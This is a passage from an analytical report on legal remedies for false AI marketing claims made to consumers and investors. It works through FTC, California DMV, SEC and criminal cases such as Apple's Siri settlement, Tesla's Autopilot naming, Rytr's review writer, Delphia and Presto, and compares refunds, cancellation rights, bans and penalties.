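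In the Air AI case, by contrast, the FTC gave the defendants notice and asked for a restraining order, business records and early access to evidence, but its *Plaintiff's Noticed Motion for a Temporary Restraining Order and Other Equitable Relief* (2025) does not request an asset freeze. By then O'Donnell's email was a year old. If the email was true, a freeze would have saved almost nothing, and the FTC would have needed to act in 2023 or early 2024, when the money was still coming in.

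Other cases suggest that 0.28% is unusually low even for this kind of seller. Ecom Genie, which also sold business opportunities in online retail, faced a judgment of nearly $14 million. The FTC (2025) announced that its operators and related companies had to hand over about $1.7 million in cash, other property worth more than $300,000 and an interest in Canadian real estate. Even without the real estate, that is about 14% of the judgment. An enforcer with limited staff would probably do more for buyers by freezing one active seller's assets early than by winning a large judgment against a seller that has already run out of money.

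### Apple's advertisements for a Siri that wasn't ready

Apple can afford to pay, so the difficulty is getting the money to the people it misled. At its developer conference in June 2024, Apple presented a more capable version of Siri as part of Apple Intelligence. It promoted the new Siri in advertisements and videos when the iPhone 16 went on sale that September, but the phones came without it. In March 2025 Apple postponed the features and withdrew the advertisements after several months, according to Fortune (2026).

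The NAD, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, found that Apple's "Available Now" claim implied that the updated Siri would be ready when the phones launched. Apple replied that nearly two dozen Apple Intelligence features were available and that it had always said the rest would come in stages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities*. By then the Siri advertisements had stopped and Apple had announced the delay. The main remedy still missing was money for people who had already bought a phone, which the NAD can't order.

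Buyers sued Apple on 19 March 2025. They alleged that it had promoted features that did not yet exist (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In May 2026, Apple agreed to pay $250 million without admitting fault. The settlement covers about 36 to 37 million devices, including every iPhone 16 model and certain iPhone 15 models, bought in the United States between 10 June 2024 and 29 March 2025.

The payment starts at $25 per device. It rises to as much as $95 if few people claim, and falls below $25 if too many do. If every eligible device were claimed, the $250 million fund would pay about $7 for each. At $25 each the fund covers 10 million devices, roughly 28% of the total, and at $95 it covers about 2.6 million, or 7%. These figures don't allow for lawyers' fees and other costs. Tsai (2026), in *Delayed Siri Features Settlement*, quotes a guess that the lawyers will get 25%, or $62.5 million,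 which is a common share. The table shows how that would change the payments.

| Devices with a valid claim | Share of 36.5 million | Payment per device before fees | Payment after a 25% fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36.5 million | 100% | $6.85 | $5.14 |
| 10 million | 27% | $25 | $18.75 |
| 3.07 million | 8% | $81 | $61 |
| 2.63 million | 7% | $95 | $71 |

The third row matches the latest estimate. *What is the Apple Siri settlement?* (Lake, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the buyers' lawyers expected at least $61 per iPhone unless claims rose sharply. That implies claims for about 3 million devices if fees take a quarter of the fund, and somewhat more if fees take less. Either way, the owners of roughly nine out of ten eligible iPhones would get nothing.

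Claims close on 21 December 2026, and the settlement still needs final approval. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) shows that the judge gave preliminary approval after a hearing on 8 July 2026, although some news reports had announced it in May and June. 9to5Mac reports that the final hearing is on 29 September 2027, with payments at least 60 days later. On that schedule, someone who bought an iPhone 16 on its first day of sale would wait more than three years for a payment of about $61.

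### What the Siri buyers lost

Tsai doubts that $25 is much consolation to someone who spent over $800 on a phone for features that never arrived. But he points out that a longer return period would not help much either, because months later most people no longer have their old phone to go back to.

The buyers argued that Apple's advertising let it charge more for the phones, according to The Daily Record's *Apple settles lawsuit over late Siri AI features for $250M* (2026). On this theory, each buyer lost the difference between what they paid for the phone and what it would have sold for if Apple had advertised it honestly. If that difference was $50, buyers lost about $1.8 billion and the settlement returns about 14% of it. If it was $7, the settlement covers the full loss, before fees.

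Apple could answer that the iPhone 16 started at $799, the same price as the iPhone 15 a year earlier. This weakens the theory but doesn't refute it, because Apple might have had to cut the price or sell fewer phones if it had said the new Siri was at least a year away. An expert could estimate the difference in price by asking shoppers to choose between phones with and without the feature at various prices. Without such an estimate, we can't tell whether $250 million is generous.

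The claim form doesn't fit the theory very well. A higher price harms every buyer, including those who never saw a Siri advertisement. But according to iClarified (2026), claimants must certify that they expected the Siri features when they bought the phone and did not receive them. That requirement suits a theory in which only buyers who relied on the advertisements deserve compensation.

Under Clarkson Law Firm's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), final approval ends the legal claims of the whole class, so a buyer who did not opt out in time can't sue Apple over the same matter later, even if they never applied for a payment or received one.

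### Why most buyers never claim

Apple's rate of about 8% is not unusual. In September 2019 the FTC's staff published a study of 149 consumer class actions. In the median settlement that required a claim, 9% of the people notified filed one. The average was 4% when the staff gave more weight to settlements with more people, so the largest settlements tended to have lower claim rates. The comparison is rough because the study counted people and the Apple estimate counts devices, but it suggests that Apple's settlement is doing fairly well for its size. Heavy publicity and the $61 payment may have encouraged people to file.

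Claims rates can be low even if buyers aren't especially lazy. Suppose 80% of buyers receive the email, 40% of those open it, half of those believe it is genuine and start the form, and 60% of those finish. The claims rate is then just under 10% (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6). Apple's form asks for proof of purchase, such as a serial number, and for the buyer's Apple Account details and phone number. These are reasonable questions for preventing fraud, but a scammer would ask for the same information.

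Sending buyers a cheque without requiring a claim form avoids most of these steps. If 95% of addresses are correct and 75% of people cash the cheque, about 710 of every 1,000 buyers get their money, compared with about 96 when they must file a claim form. This method requires a list of who bought what, so FTC settlements make sellers hand over their customer records. The Growth Cave defendants must supply whatever the FTC asks for within 14 days.

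Apple presumably knows which accounts activated which phones, so it could have credited most buyers automatically. Apple would have paid the same total, because when payments are between $25 and $95 per device, a low number of claims only changes how the fund is divided. But buyers would have received about $5 per device instead of $61. If everyone overpaid, giving everyone $5 is fairer, and the money would have reached tens of millions more people. A claim form makes more sense when only some buyers were harmed and the seller can't tell which ones from its records.

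Settlement negotiators therefore have reason to ask about the claims rate before the total. A $10 million fund that pays by claim form and returns unclaimed money to the seller may cost the seller about $1 million. A $3 million fund that mails cheques could pay buyers twice as much.

### Letting customers cancel

Refunds are hard to calculate when a product works to some degree, as Workado's detector did. A right to cancel avoids the calculation, because each customer decides whether the product is worth the remaining payments.

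Evolv, which sells AI-powered scanners for finding weapons, agreed in a November 2024 settlement to let certain schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023 cancel their contracts. Evolv's contracts typically ran for several years. The FTC alleged that Evolv had claimed its scanners would detect weapons while ignoring harmless personal items, and that in October 2022 they had missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student at school. The school raised the scanners' sensitivity, and about half of the alarms that followed were false. The settlement included no payment. The FTC had sued in federal court, where since *AMG* it can't win refunds for ordinary deception, so a right to cancel was probably among the best terms it could get for the schools.

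Suppose a school signed a four-year contract in July 2022 at $60,000 a year and cancelled in July 2025. It would save the last $60,000 but get back none of the $180,000 it had already paid. If it had been able to cancel after the first year, it would have saved three times as much. The right to cancel loses value every month, so an enforcer who wants it should ask for it early, perhaps as an interim measure while the case continues.

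Cancelling has other limits. A school that gives up its scanners has to find the money and staff for something else, and an administrator who recommended the purchase may not want to admit a mistake. The notice to customers therefore has to state what the scanners missed, and in how many tests. But a seller can honour a cancellation even if it has no cash, because it loses only future income.

Cancelling loans would have helped some of Air AI's buyers, who were still paying for software they could not use. For a buyer with a $17,000 loan, it would have been worth over 300 times the refund of about $51. But the loans came from outside lenders, and the FTC sued only Air AI, its related companies and their owners.

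## Banning or suspending the seller

The ban on selling business opportunities is probably the part of the settlement that hurts Air AI's owners most, because they are paying so little. A ban stops a seller from doing something even honestly, whereas an order like Workado's lets a company keep selling as long as it has evidence for its claims.

Authorities use four kinds of ban, often in combination:

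| Ban on | What the seller loses | Example | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A line of business | The right to sell a whole category of product | Air AI and business opportunities | The false claim is the only reason anyone buys |
| A person | The right to do so through any company | Air AI's owners | The operator could easily start again |
| A product | One product or feature | Rytr's review writer | The product has hardly any honest use |
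| Trading for a set period | A licence, usually for days or weeks | Tesla's dealer licence in California | A licensed company has a working product and won't change what it says about it |

To choose between them, an enforcer can ask how much of the business would be left if the seller told the truth. If FBA Machine had told people they would probably lose money on its online shops, it would have had no customers, so banning it takes nothing useful from the public. Workado could have advertised 74.5% accuracy and still sold some subscriptions. Only its accuracy claim was wrong, so banning it from selling detectors would have taken away a product that some people want.

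Banning only the company does little if its owner can quickly register another. Air AI's owners already had six companies. These orders therefore name individuals, much as the SEC's officer bars do for public companies.

### Bans on selling business opportunities

The FTC's rule defines a business opportunity as, roughly, an offer to start someone in business for a fee, with a promise to find them customers or outlets or to buy back what they produce. A typical ban covers advertising and selling such offers, and usually helping others sell them.

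Such a ban has two advantages over an order requiring the seller to hold proof of its claims. The order would mostly repeat the Business Opportunity Rule's evidence requirement, which the FTC says sellers like Air AI ignored. A ban is also much easier to enforce. If a banned owner sells another AI reseller licence, the FTC has to prove only the sale, not what the buyers earned.

The ban on selling business opportunities still lets Air AI's owners sell their phone agent to a dentist who wants her calls answered, because she isn't buying a new business. In principle that is a good result, since the ban removes the pitch for a new business and leaves the software on the market. But the software was allegedly bad at booking appointments, and the ban doesn't stop anyone from telling the dentist that it is excellent. An order therefore also needs a clause against misrepresenting any product, like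 the one in accessiBe's order.

A banned operator who wants to come back has several ways to try:

- He can relabel the offer. A reseller licence becomes a coaching course, a franchise or a software subscription "with income potential". Whether the ban still applies depends on how the order defines a business opportunity, so a drafter should define it by what the buyer is led to expect and not by what the seller calls it.
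- He can put the new company in the name of a relative or a former employee. A federal court order also binds people who knowingly help a defendant to break it, but the FTC first has to connect them to him.
- He can stay out of sight and write the sales scripts or supply the leads for a fee.

FTC orders against individuals usually make them report new names, jobs and businesses for years, but this works only if they report honestly. Searching for the old sales script will probably work better, because a seller who changes his company's name has little reason to change wording that worked. The same telephone numbers or payment accounts may turn up too. Air AI's salespeople are a bigger problem. They know how to use a refund guarantee to close a sale, and a ban on the owners doesn't stop them from doing so for a new employer unless that employer is a front for the owners.

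### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla's product works, and millions of people would still buy its cars if the driver-assistance features had plainer names. Tesla started using the name "Autopilot" for these features in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" in 2016. From May 2021, its website also described a system designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, maintained that cars with these features could not drive themselves when Tesla made these claims, and still could not at the time of its decision in December 2025.

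The DMV began investigating Tesla in 2021 and filed its first accusations in July 2022. The remedies it sought could include suspending Tesla's licence to sell cars and making the company compensate drivers, according to KSL's *California regulator claims Tesla falsely advertised Autopilot, Full Self-Driving*. The DMV filed again in November 2023, the date its own announcements now give.

Tesla replied that the DMV had known about both names for years without objecting, and that the case violated its right to free speech, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). At the hearing in July 2025, Tesla also claimed a right to a jury, according to the Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025). Intuit later won its case against the FTC with a similar argument. Winning with that argument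 is harder against a state agency, because the Supreme Court has never held that the Seventh Amendment, which guarantees juries in federal civil cases, applies to the states.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days and issued a proposed decision on 20 November 2025. The judge found that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual" and that "Autopilot" was an unlawful use of ambiguity, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site that is very critical of Tesla on this subject, also reports that Tesla's own expert polled buyers and found about a third at least partly confused about what the systems could do. The judge recommended suspending Tesla's licences to manufacture and to sell for 30 days.

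The DMV makes the final decision on such recommendations. On 16 December it accepted the findings but reduced the penalty, according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, so it would never take effect. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot", after which it would suspend the dealer licence for 30 days. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Faces California Sales Halt Over Marketing of Autopilot* (2025) reported a 90-day delay before any suspension, to allow time for an appeal.

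In January 2026 Tesla stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. On 17 February the DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using the name in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

Four days earlier, Tesla had sued the DMV. It asked a Los Angeles court to cancel the order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026). Tesla argues, among other things, that the DMV never proved that Tesla's names had confused anyone. No court appears to have ruled on the suit by early December 2026. If Tesla wins, it could presumably use the word again.

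### What the threat of suspension changed

Tesla used the name "Autopilot" for eleven years, including almost three and a half after the first accusations, and dropped it within nine weeks of the DMV's decision. This looks like strong evidence that suspensions work, and it is probably the best available evidence that any remedy has changed a large company's wording, though it needs some qualification.

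The DMV raised the possibility of Tesla losing its licence in 2022, but Tesla changed its use of "Autopilot" only after the DMV set a fixed penalty and a fixed date. An invented example shows why this might matter. A company sells 10,000 cars a month in a state and makes $4,000 on each. If three quarters of its customers would wait out a 30-day suspension, it would lose 2,500 sales, or $10 million. While the company thinks there is a 5% chance of suspension, its expected loss is $500,000, which is less than a famous product name is worth. Once a decision sets a deadline, suspension is almost certain unless the company changes a word, so the expected loss from keeping the name rises to nearly $10 million.

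Tesla also had reason to take the DMV's threat seriously. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* reports that the agency rarely takes such drastic action against manufacturers but pulled a licence in 2023 in a case involving General Motors.

Tesla had already changed the more misleading of the two names, replacing "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" after the November 2023 accusations. The accusations alone may have prompted this change, but Tesla also faced other pressures, including lawsuits over crashes. The new name still puts the false claim first and the correction in brackets, so drivers have to work out how a car can be both fully self-driving and supervised.

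Tesla may have had commercial reasons as well. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading 'Autopilot' marketing* points out that ending Autopilot pushed owners towards Full Self-Driving, which they have to pay for. On 14 February, the day the DMV's deadline expired, Tesla also stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-time $8,000 and offered it only as a $99 monthly subscription. California could not have required Tesla to drop a product in Canada, so either Tesla found it simpler to make one change everywhere or it wanted to make the change anyway. The nine weeks suggest that the deadline at least determined the timing.

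The remedy also did not help people who had already bought the software. The DMV's announcements mention no restitution and no notice to owners, although the agency had raised the possibility of restitution in 2022. Buyers have to sue for themselves. In October 2026, an appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a class, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026).

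Few AI companies could face the same threat, because most of them need no licence to sell software. The threat could work where the claim comes from a licensed business, such as a lender, a clinic or a car dealer. A regulator with this power would do well to stay the suspension, as in Tesla's case. An immediate suspension would have hurt sales staff and customers waiting for cars, and Tesla would have had less reason to change the name once the suspension had begun.

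### Rytr's review writer

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 "use cases", such as emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, these included "Testimonial & Review". A user chose a tone, typed a few words and got a finished review. According to the FTC's complaint, one user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool wrote a review in the voice of a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less. Unlimited output cost $29 a month.

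Rytr's AI did what the company advertised. The FTC was worried about false claims that Rytr's customers might publish about roofers, handbags and removal firms. The case tests how far a ban can reach beyond the company that makes a false claim.

In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive, and of an unfair practice. Rytr settled, and an order made final on 16 December 2024 barred it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews or testimonials, or advertised as doing so. Rytr could keep its other 42 use cases, and users could still ask a general writing tool for a review. The commissioners split three to two in both September and December.

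The case for the ban rests mainly on how many reviews subscribers generated. The FTC found that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews, 114 more than 1,000, and 630 more than 100. If the larger groups include the smaller ones, those 630 subscribers produced at least 380,000 reviews. One generated over 39,200 in December 2022 for "replica" designer handbags and watches, about 1,260 a day, which is more than any honest customer would write. Truth in Advertising (2024), a consumer group, stressed that a user could get a detailed review by entering only a product's name, with no description of their experience. Consumer Reports (2024) also supported the order and argued that fake reviews persist because the companies behind them, including platforms that tolerate them, face so few consequences.

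Both dissents appeared in the Federal Register (2024), the US government's official journal. Melissa Holyoak wrote that the FTC had no evidence that anyone had posted any of these reviews. She also thought the tool had real benefits. For example, a dog owner might see shedding mentioned in a draft, remember that the shampoo had made it worse, correct the draft, and post a better review than the owner would have written alone. Holyoak argued that even if Rytr had broken the law, banning the whole service went too far, because the harm came from what users did with it.

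Andrew Ferguson objected to holding Rytr liable at all. On the majority's theory, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law too. He relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 ruling that selling Betamax video recorders did not infringe copyright merely because people could use them to copy broadcasts illegally. He accepted that the FTC can act against a product with no reasonable use except deception, or against a supplier of an ordinary product who knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to deceive. In 1963, for example, a court held a watch company liable because it knew that a firm licensed to use its trademark was misleading buyers and did nothing.

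Holyoak's example of a dog owner is believable, but a dog owner needs only one review, so it doesn't explain the 39,200 reviews. Ferguson was right, though, that the FTC did not connect those reviews to a deceived customer. It is hard to see why, because its staff had Rytr's records and could have searched online for some of the sentences.

The FTC could have issued a narrower order limiting each subscriber to, say, ten reviews a month, which would have kept the drafting aid and ended bulk production. Consumer groups suggested something similar, asking the FTC to make Rytr restrict output when prompts were clearly meant for bulk reviews. They wanted this in addition to the ban, and the FTC (2024) replied that the ban was already broad enough.

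### Why the FTC set the Rytr order aside

President Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI called for an action plan, which the White House published in July. The plan directed the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions, and to seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also directed the agency to review its investigations, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*.

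Inside Privacy reported in *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* that the FTC cancelled the order on 22 December 2025, and that the cancellation was its first action under the plan. The order had been in force for 53 weeks and was meant to last 20 years. Ferguson, who had become chairman, and Mark Meador voted 2–0 to cancel it. Rytr consented, so nobody argued for keeping the ban.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* closely follows the reasoning of the two dissents. The commissioners concluded that the facts alleged in 2024 did not amount to a violation. They reasoned that an order that corrects no violation protects nobody, so any burden it places on innovation is undue. They gave no evidence of how the ban had burdened Rytr, which had stopped offering the feature before the FTC announced the case. Their finding that the order unduly burdened innovation therefore depends entirely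 on their conclusion that there was no violation.

That limits which past orders the review is likely to undo. The same document cites the DoNotPay order as proper enforcement because DoNotPay deceived people about its own AI, and Ferguson voted for that case on the day he dissented in Rytr's. Orders like Workado's and accessiBe's look safe for the same reason. In the Rytr matter, the agency has shifted its attention from the tool to the people who publish fake reviews, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement with AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026). A rule the commissioners adopted unanimously in August 2024 already forbids such reviews.

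No court has ruled on either of the Commission's positions on Rytr. The 2024 order was a settlement and nobody contested the 2025 order, so a later Commission could return to the earlier position.

### When a ban can reach a supplier

For now, a ban that is meant to last must rest on a deception that the company committed itself or knowingly supplied. The FTC listed three situations in which a supplier can be liable for what its customers tell the public:

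1. It gives them deceptive marketing material.
2. Its product is inherently deceptive, with no legitimate use.
3. It knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use the product to break the law.

"Reason to know" extends the third situation beyond deliberate help, so a company can't escape liability by refusing to look. MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, which allegedly supplied Cox's sales material, fit the first situation. The cases against Tesla and Air AI didn't need to rely on helping someone else deceive, because those companies made the claims themselves.

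A harder case would be a fictional company, Chatforge, that supplies a general chatbot for other businesses to sell under their own brands. Forty of those businesses name it "Licensed Therapist". Chatforge didn't write those words, and the chatbot has many honest uses, so the first two situations don't apply. But each business typed the name into a form on Chatforge's system. Whether that gives Chatforge reason to know about the false claims probably depends on whether anyone there reads the names, or should.

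Before asking for a ban, an enforcer could save some of the published pages, match them to Chatforge's accounts, and send the company a letter listing the matches. If Chatforge closes the forty accounts, the deception has stopped and a ban on its product would hurt only the honest clients. If it keeps taking money from those accounts, it can no longer say that it didn't know, and the enforcer has the evidence that was missing in Rytr's case.

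## Remedies for false AI claims made to investors

A false claim about AI harms investors, even those who never use the product, by raising the price they pay for shares. Suppose a software company says its AI works without human help, and its shares sell for $20. If everyone knew that people did most of the work, the shares would sell for $14, so each buyer overpays by $6 a share.

Whether anyone can return the investor's $6 depends on who received it. A company that sold new shares has the money unless it has spent it. But if the investor bought on a stock exchange, the $6 went to another shareholder, who may have believed the claim too. In that case, a fine on the company falls on its shareholders, including misled investors who still hold their shares. If there are 10 million shares, a $2 million fine costs them 20 cents a share. Shareholders avoid this cost if the executives, who usually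 chose the wording of the claim, pay instead.

Learning the truth also helps an investor less than it helps a customer. A customer who finds out that a text detector is unreliable can stop using it, but a shareholder can't avoid the loss by selling, because the share price falls as soon as the truth is public. The correction protects people who haven't yet bought shares.

### Delphia's half-finished correction

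Delphia, a Toronto firm, used algorithms to manage portfolios for ordinary people. From 2019 it claimed to choose investments using machine learning on its clients' data, including data from their social media and bank accounts. On its website, it promised to predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big". Its clients were both customers and investors, since they were buying the management of their money.

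SEC examiners noticed these claims during an examination of the firm. In July 2021 Delphia admitted to them that it had never used any client data and had no algorithm that could, according to Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024). The SEC did not sue at that point. It relied on the firm to put things right, which is about the mildest remedy it has. Over the next two years:

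- In August 2021 Delphia changed the brochure that it files with the SEC, which now said that it did not use client data to make investment decisions. It left this out of the brochure's summary of material changes, as Crowell & Moring's *SEC Enforcement Actions Signal Enhanced Scrutiny Around “AI Washing”* (2024) points out.
- In October 2021 it told the examiners that it would review all its marketing and correct anything false about client data. It also created a compliance manager's post and hired two outside compliance firms.
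- During 2021 and 2022 it sent new clients emails telling them that their data was helping to train its algorithm.
- In November 2022 it issued a press release saying that its algorithms combined members' data with commercial data to make predictions up to two years ahead.
- Its website made the claim about predicting winners until August 2023.

The false claims continued for 25 months after Delphia admitted they were false. The firm had corrected the document that regulators read most closely but left much of what clients read unchanged.

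The SEC blamed confusion at Delphia, which had no social media policy and had several employees and consultants reviewing its advertising without clear responsibilities. Confusion is a believable explanation for an email sent automatically to every new client, since it will keep going out until somebody remembers it, but a weaker one for the website. Delphia had also told certain investors that it wasn't using client data because it had not collected enough, so some people there knew that the data wasn't being used.

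The Delphia case shows that the examiners should have asked in October 2021 for a list of every page, post and automatic email that mentioned client data, with a removal date for each. A month later, an examiner could have signed up as a client and checked the welcome email. The case can't show how often informal corrections fail, because a firm that fixed everything after an examination would probably never appear in an enforcement case.

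In March 2024 Delphia agreed to a censure, a cease-and-desist order and a $225,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2024) announced no payment to clients. Their losses would have been hard to calculate, because a portfolio chosen without their data may have done just as well. The penalty also didn't address the personal data that some clients had handed over for a purpose it never served.

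The SEC settled with Global Predictions, a San Francisco adviser that called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not produce documents to support the claim. It also advertised AI-driven forecasts that it didn't have. Its chatbot passed recommendations on to clients but did not generate them. Global Predictions paid $175,000, removed the advertisements, hired a consultant to review its marketing and trained its staff. The settlement came seven months after it registered as an adviser.

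Delphia kept making false claims for two years after admitting to them, yet it paid only $50,000 more than Global Predictions, which had been registered for seven months. The comparison is rough because Global Predictions had other violations. It claimed more than $6 billion of assets on its platform while reporting none under its management, and one of its testimonials came from a close relative of the chief executive. Still, an extra $50,000 would give a firm little reason to clean up thoroughly after an examination.

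### Rimar and bars on individuals

In the Rimar case, the SEC made the people responsible pay. Itai Liptz owned and ran the Rimar companies. With help from Clifford Boro, a board member, he raised nearly $4 million from 45 investors to develop an investment adviser that supposedly traded securities with AI. According to the SEC (2024), the two men also misrepresented the firm's returns and the assets it managed, and Liptz spent company money on himself. Liptz agreed to pay $213,611 in disgorgement and interest plus a $250,000 penalty, and Boro agreed to pay a $60,000 penalty.

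The disgorgement is about 5% of what the investors put in. Split equally among the 45 investors, it would give each about $4,750, compared with an average investment of about $89,000. This gap is to be expected because the Supreme Court's *Liu* decision limits disgorgement to the wrongdoer's net profits. The SEC can also put penalties into a fund for victims, which in this case would more than double the money available, but its announcement doesn't mention such a fund.

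Liptz also accepted a bar from the investment industry, with a right to apply to return after five years. This bar suits Liptz because managing other people's money is a regulated job. An officer bar, which applies only to public companies, suits an executive whose company trades on a stock exchange. But the founder of a private start-up who receives an officer bar can start another private company right away and look for new investors. To stop that, the SEC would need a court to forbid the founder from raising money for any company he or she controls.

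Boro's penalty matters to other directors because the SEC had to allege so little about what he knew. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *SEC Settles Charges for Defrauding Investors in “AI Washing” Scheme*, the SEC said he "should have known" about the misstatements if he had taken reasonable care as a board member. A director who repeats a claim about AI without asking to see the AI is taking a personal risk.

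Individuals do not always have to pay large amounts. The founder of Destiny Robotics, which raised money for a humanoid robot and a hologram assistant, had to pay a $50,000 penalty, nearly $13,000 in profits and about $1,400 in interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Company Settles With SEC for Allegedly Misleading Investors* (2024).

### Presto's human order-takers

Presto Automation sold Presto Voice, a system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants. It raised about $55.5 million from investors when it went public in September 2022, and another $9.5 million in May 2023. The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) found three kinds of misleading statement.

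Until September 2022, every working unit ran on speech technology from another company, Hi Auto, though Presto called it "our technology". Presto then introduced its own system and told investors that it eliminated human order taking. In fact, the system turned the customer's speech into text, and workers in places such as the Philippines and India typed in every order. A later version, which Presto began piloting in June 2023, still needed a person for about 70% of orders.

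Presto also reported that over 95% of orders went through without intervention. It counted only interventions by the restaurant's own staff, so an order typed by a worker in Manila counted as automated. Several executives saw the problem, and in January 2023 one objected that investors were hearing about 95% accuracy when "AI is doing NONE of the work".

Presto corrected these claims only after learning that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed the role of Hi Auto and of the off-site workers. In November it said that more than 70% of orders needed a person. In December it explained that this figure applied to the few restaurants testing the newest version, and that at most of the others a person handled every order. An analyst who followed the company did not know how much of the work humans did until the November filing. The investigation led to the most precise correction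 of any case here, a year before there was any order.

The SEC's January 2025 order against Presto imposed no penalty, but not only because the company had cooperated. The SEC said it had also considered Presto's corrected disclosures and its finances, which were very bad. Nasdaq had suspended trading in the shares in August 2024. A week before the order, Presto (2025) announced that investors led by Remus Capital had bought its assets. The buyers put the entire Presto Voice platform, its technology and its team into a new private company with $18 million of fresh capital.

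The cease-and-desist order names only the old company, which no longer had the product. FTC orders, by contrast, usually bind a company's successors. A fine would not have helped the misled shareholders, since it would have come out of whatever the old company had left. The SEC could have charged the executives who approved the claims, but this order names none of them. More recently, the agency has moved away from bringing cases mainly against companies, according to *Setting the Tone*, Armstrong Teasdale's review of SEC chair Paul Atkins's first year.

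### Nate, Joonko and the threat of prison

Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, is charged with defrauding investors and could go to prison. He raised more than $40 million for the app, which promised to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping website with a single tap. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the app's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand.

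The alleged concealment is the main difference from Presto. Prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate, told staff to keep the figure secret and called it a trade secret. When investors asked about automation during due diligence, he allegedly told them the AI failed only in "edge cases". Prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, and hiding a dashboard is good evidence of it. The SEC settled with Presto under a provision that requires only negligence.

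Saniger faces one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each with a maximum sentence of 20 years, and a parallel SEC suit. He pleaded not guilty and is allowed to live in Spain on a $250,000 bond, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). There appears to have been no verdict as of early December 2026, so the fraud claims against him remain allegations.

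A conviction would also change what investors are owed. Criminal courts normally order fraud defendants to repay their victims' losses, not only their own profits. For Nate's investors, the difference could be tens of millions of dollars, but they would collect it only if Saniger had the money.

Joonko sold AI that was supposed to help employers find job candidates from underrepresented groups. The SEC (2024) accused its founder, Ilit Raz, of defrauding investors of at least $21 million. Prosecutors put the sum at $27 million (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Company Charged With Securities Fraud*). The SEC's charges concern invented customers, candidates and revenue more than the AI itself. An investigator can phone a supposed customer to check that it exists, so the case is weak evidence that prosecutors can readily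 prove a false claim about how well an AI works.

Joonko's former CEO, Ilit Raz, admitted fabricating data after an investor confronted her in 2023, and the company went bankrupt the following year. CTech's *Joonko to pay $500,000 to ex-CEO Ilit Raz* reports that in a bankruptcy settlement, Joonko agreed to pay her $500,000 and drop its lawsuit against her. In return, she gave up a $1.77 million claim for legal fees and any claim on the company's directors' and officers' insurance. The settlement may well have been cheaper than fighting, but creditors and investors won't get that $500,000. The criminal case and the SEC's suit, which seeks penalties and a ban on her serving as a company officer, were still open when the article was published.

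BCLP's *Artificial Intelligence Stays in the SEC's Cross-Hairs* (2024) describes an AI case in which a company's chief executive pleaded guilty to criminal charges. The SEC also charged the company's finance chief and the chair of its audit committee.

| Company | Money raised | Action against the company | Action against individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | Not a share sale | $225,000 penalty, censure | None announced |
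| Global Predictions | Not a share sale | $175,000 penalty, censure | None announced |
| Rimar | Nearly $4 million | Censure of the adviser | Chief executive pays $463,611 and leaves the industry for at least five years; director pays $60,000 |
| Presto | About $65 million | Order to stop, no penalty | None in the order |
| Nate | More than $40 million | None announced | Founder faces criminal charges and an SEC suit |
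| Joonko | At least $21 million | Bankrupt | Founder faces criminal charges and an SEC suit |

The cases involving the three companies that raised the most money have not yet led to any penalties, partly because a case serious enough for prison takes years. Delphia could settle sooner, for a sum it could afford.

### Private securities suits

Investors who want more than the SEC can recover for them have to sue. In a class action under the main federal fraud provision, they must show that the company made a false statement that mattered, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Unlike the buyers of Apple's phones, shareholders don't have to have read the false claim if the shares trade on an efficient market, because courts presume that the price reflected it.

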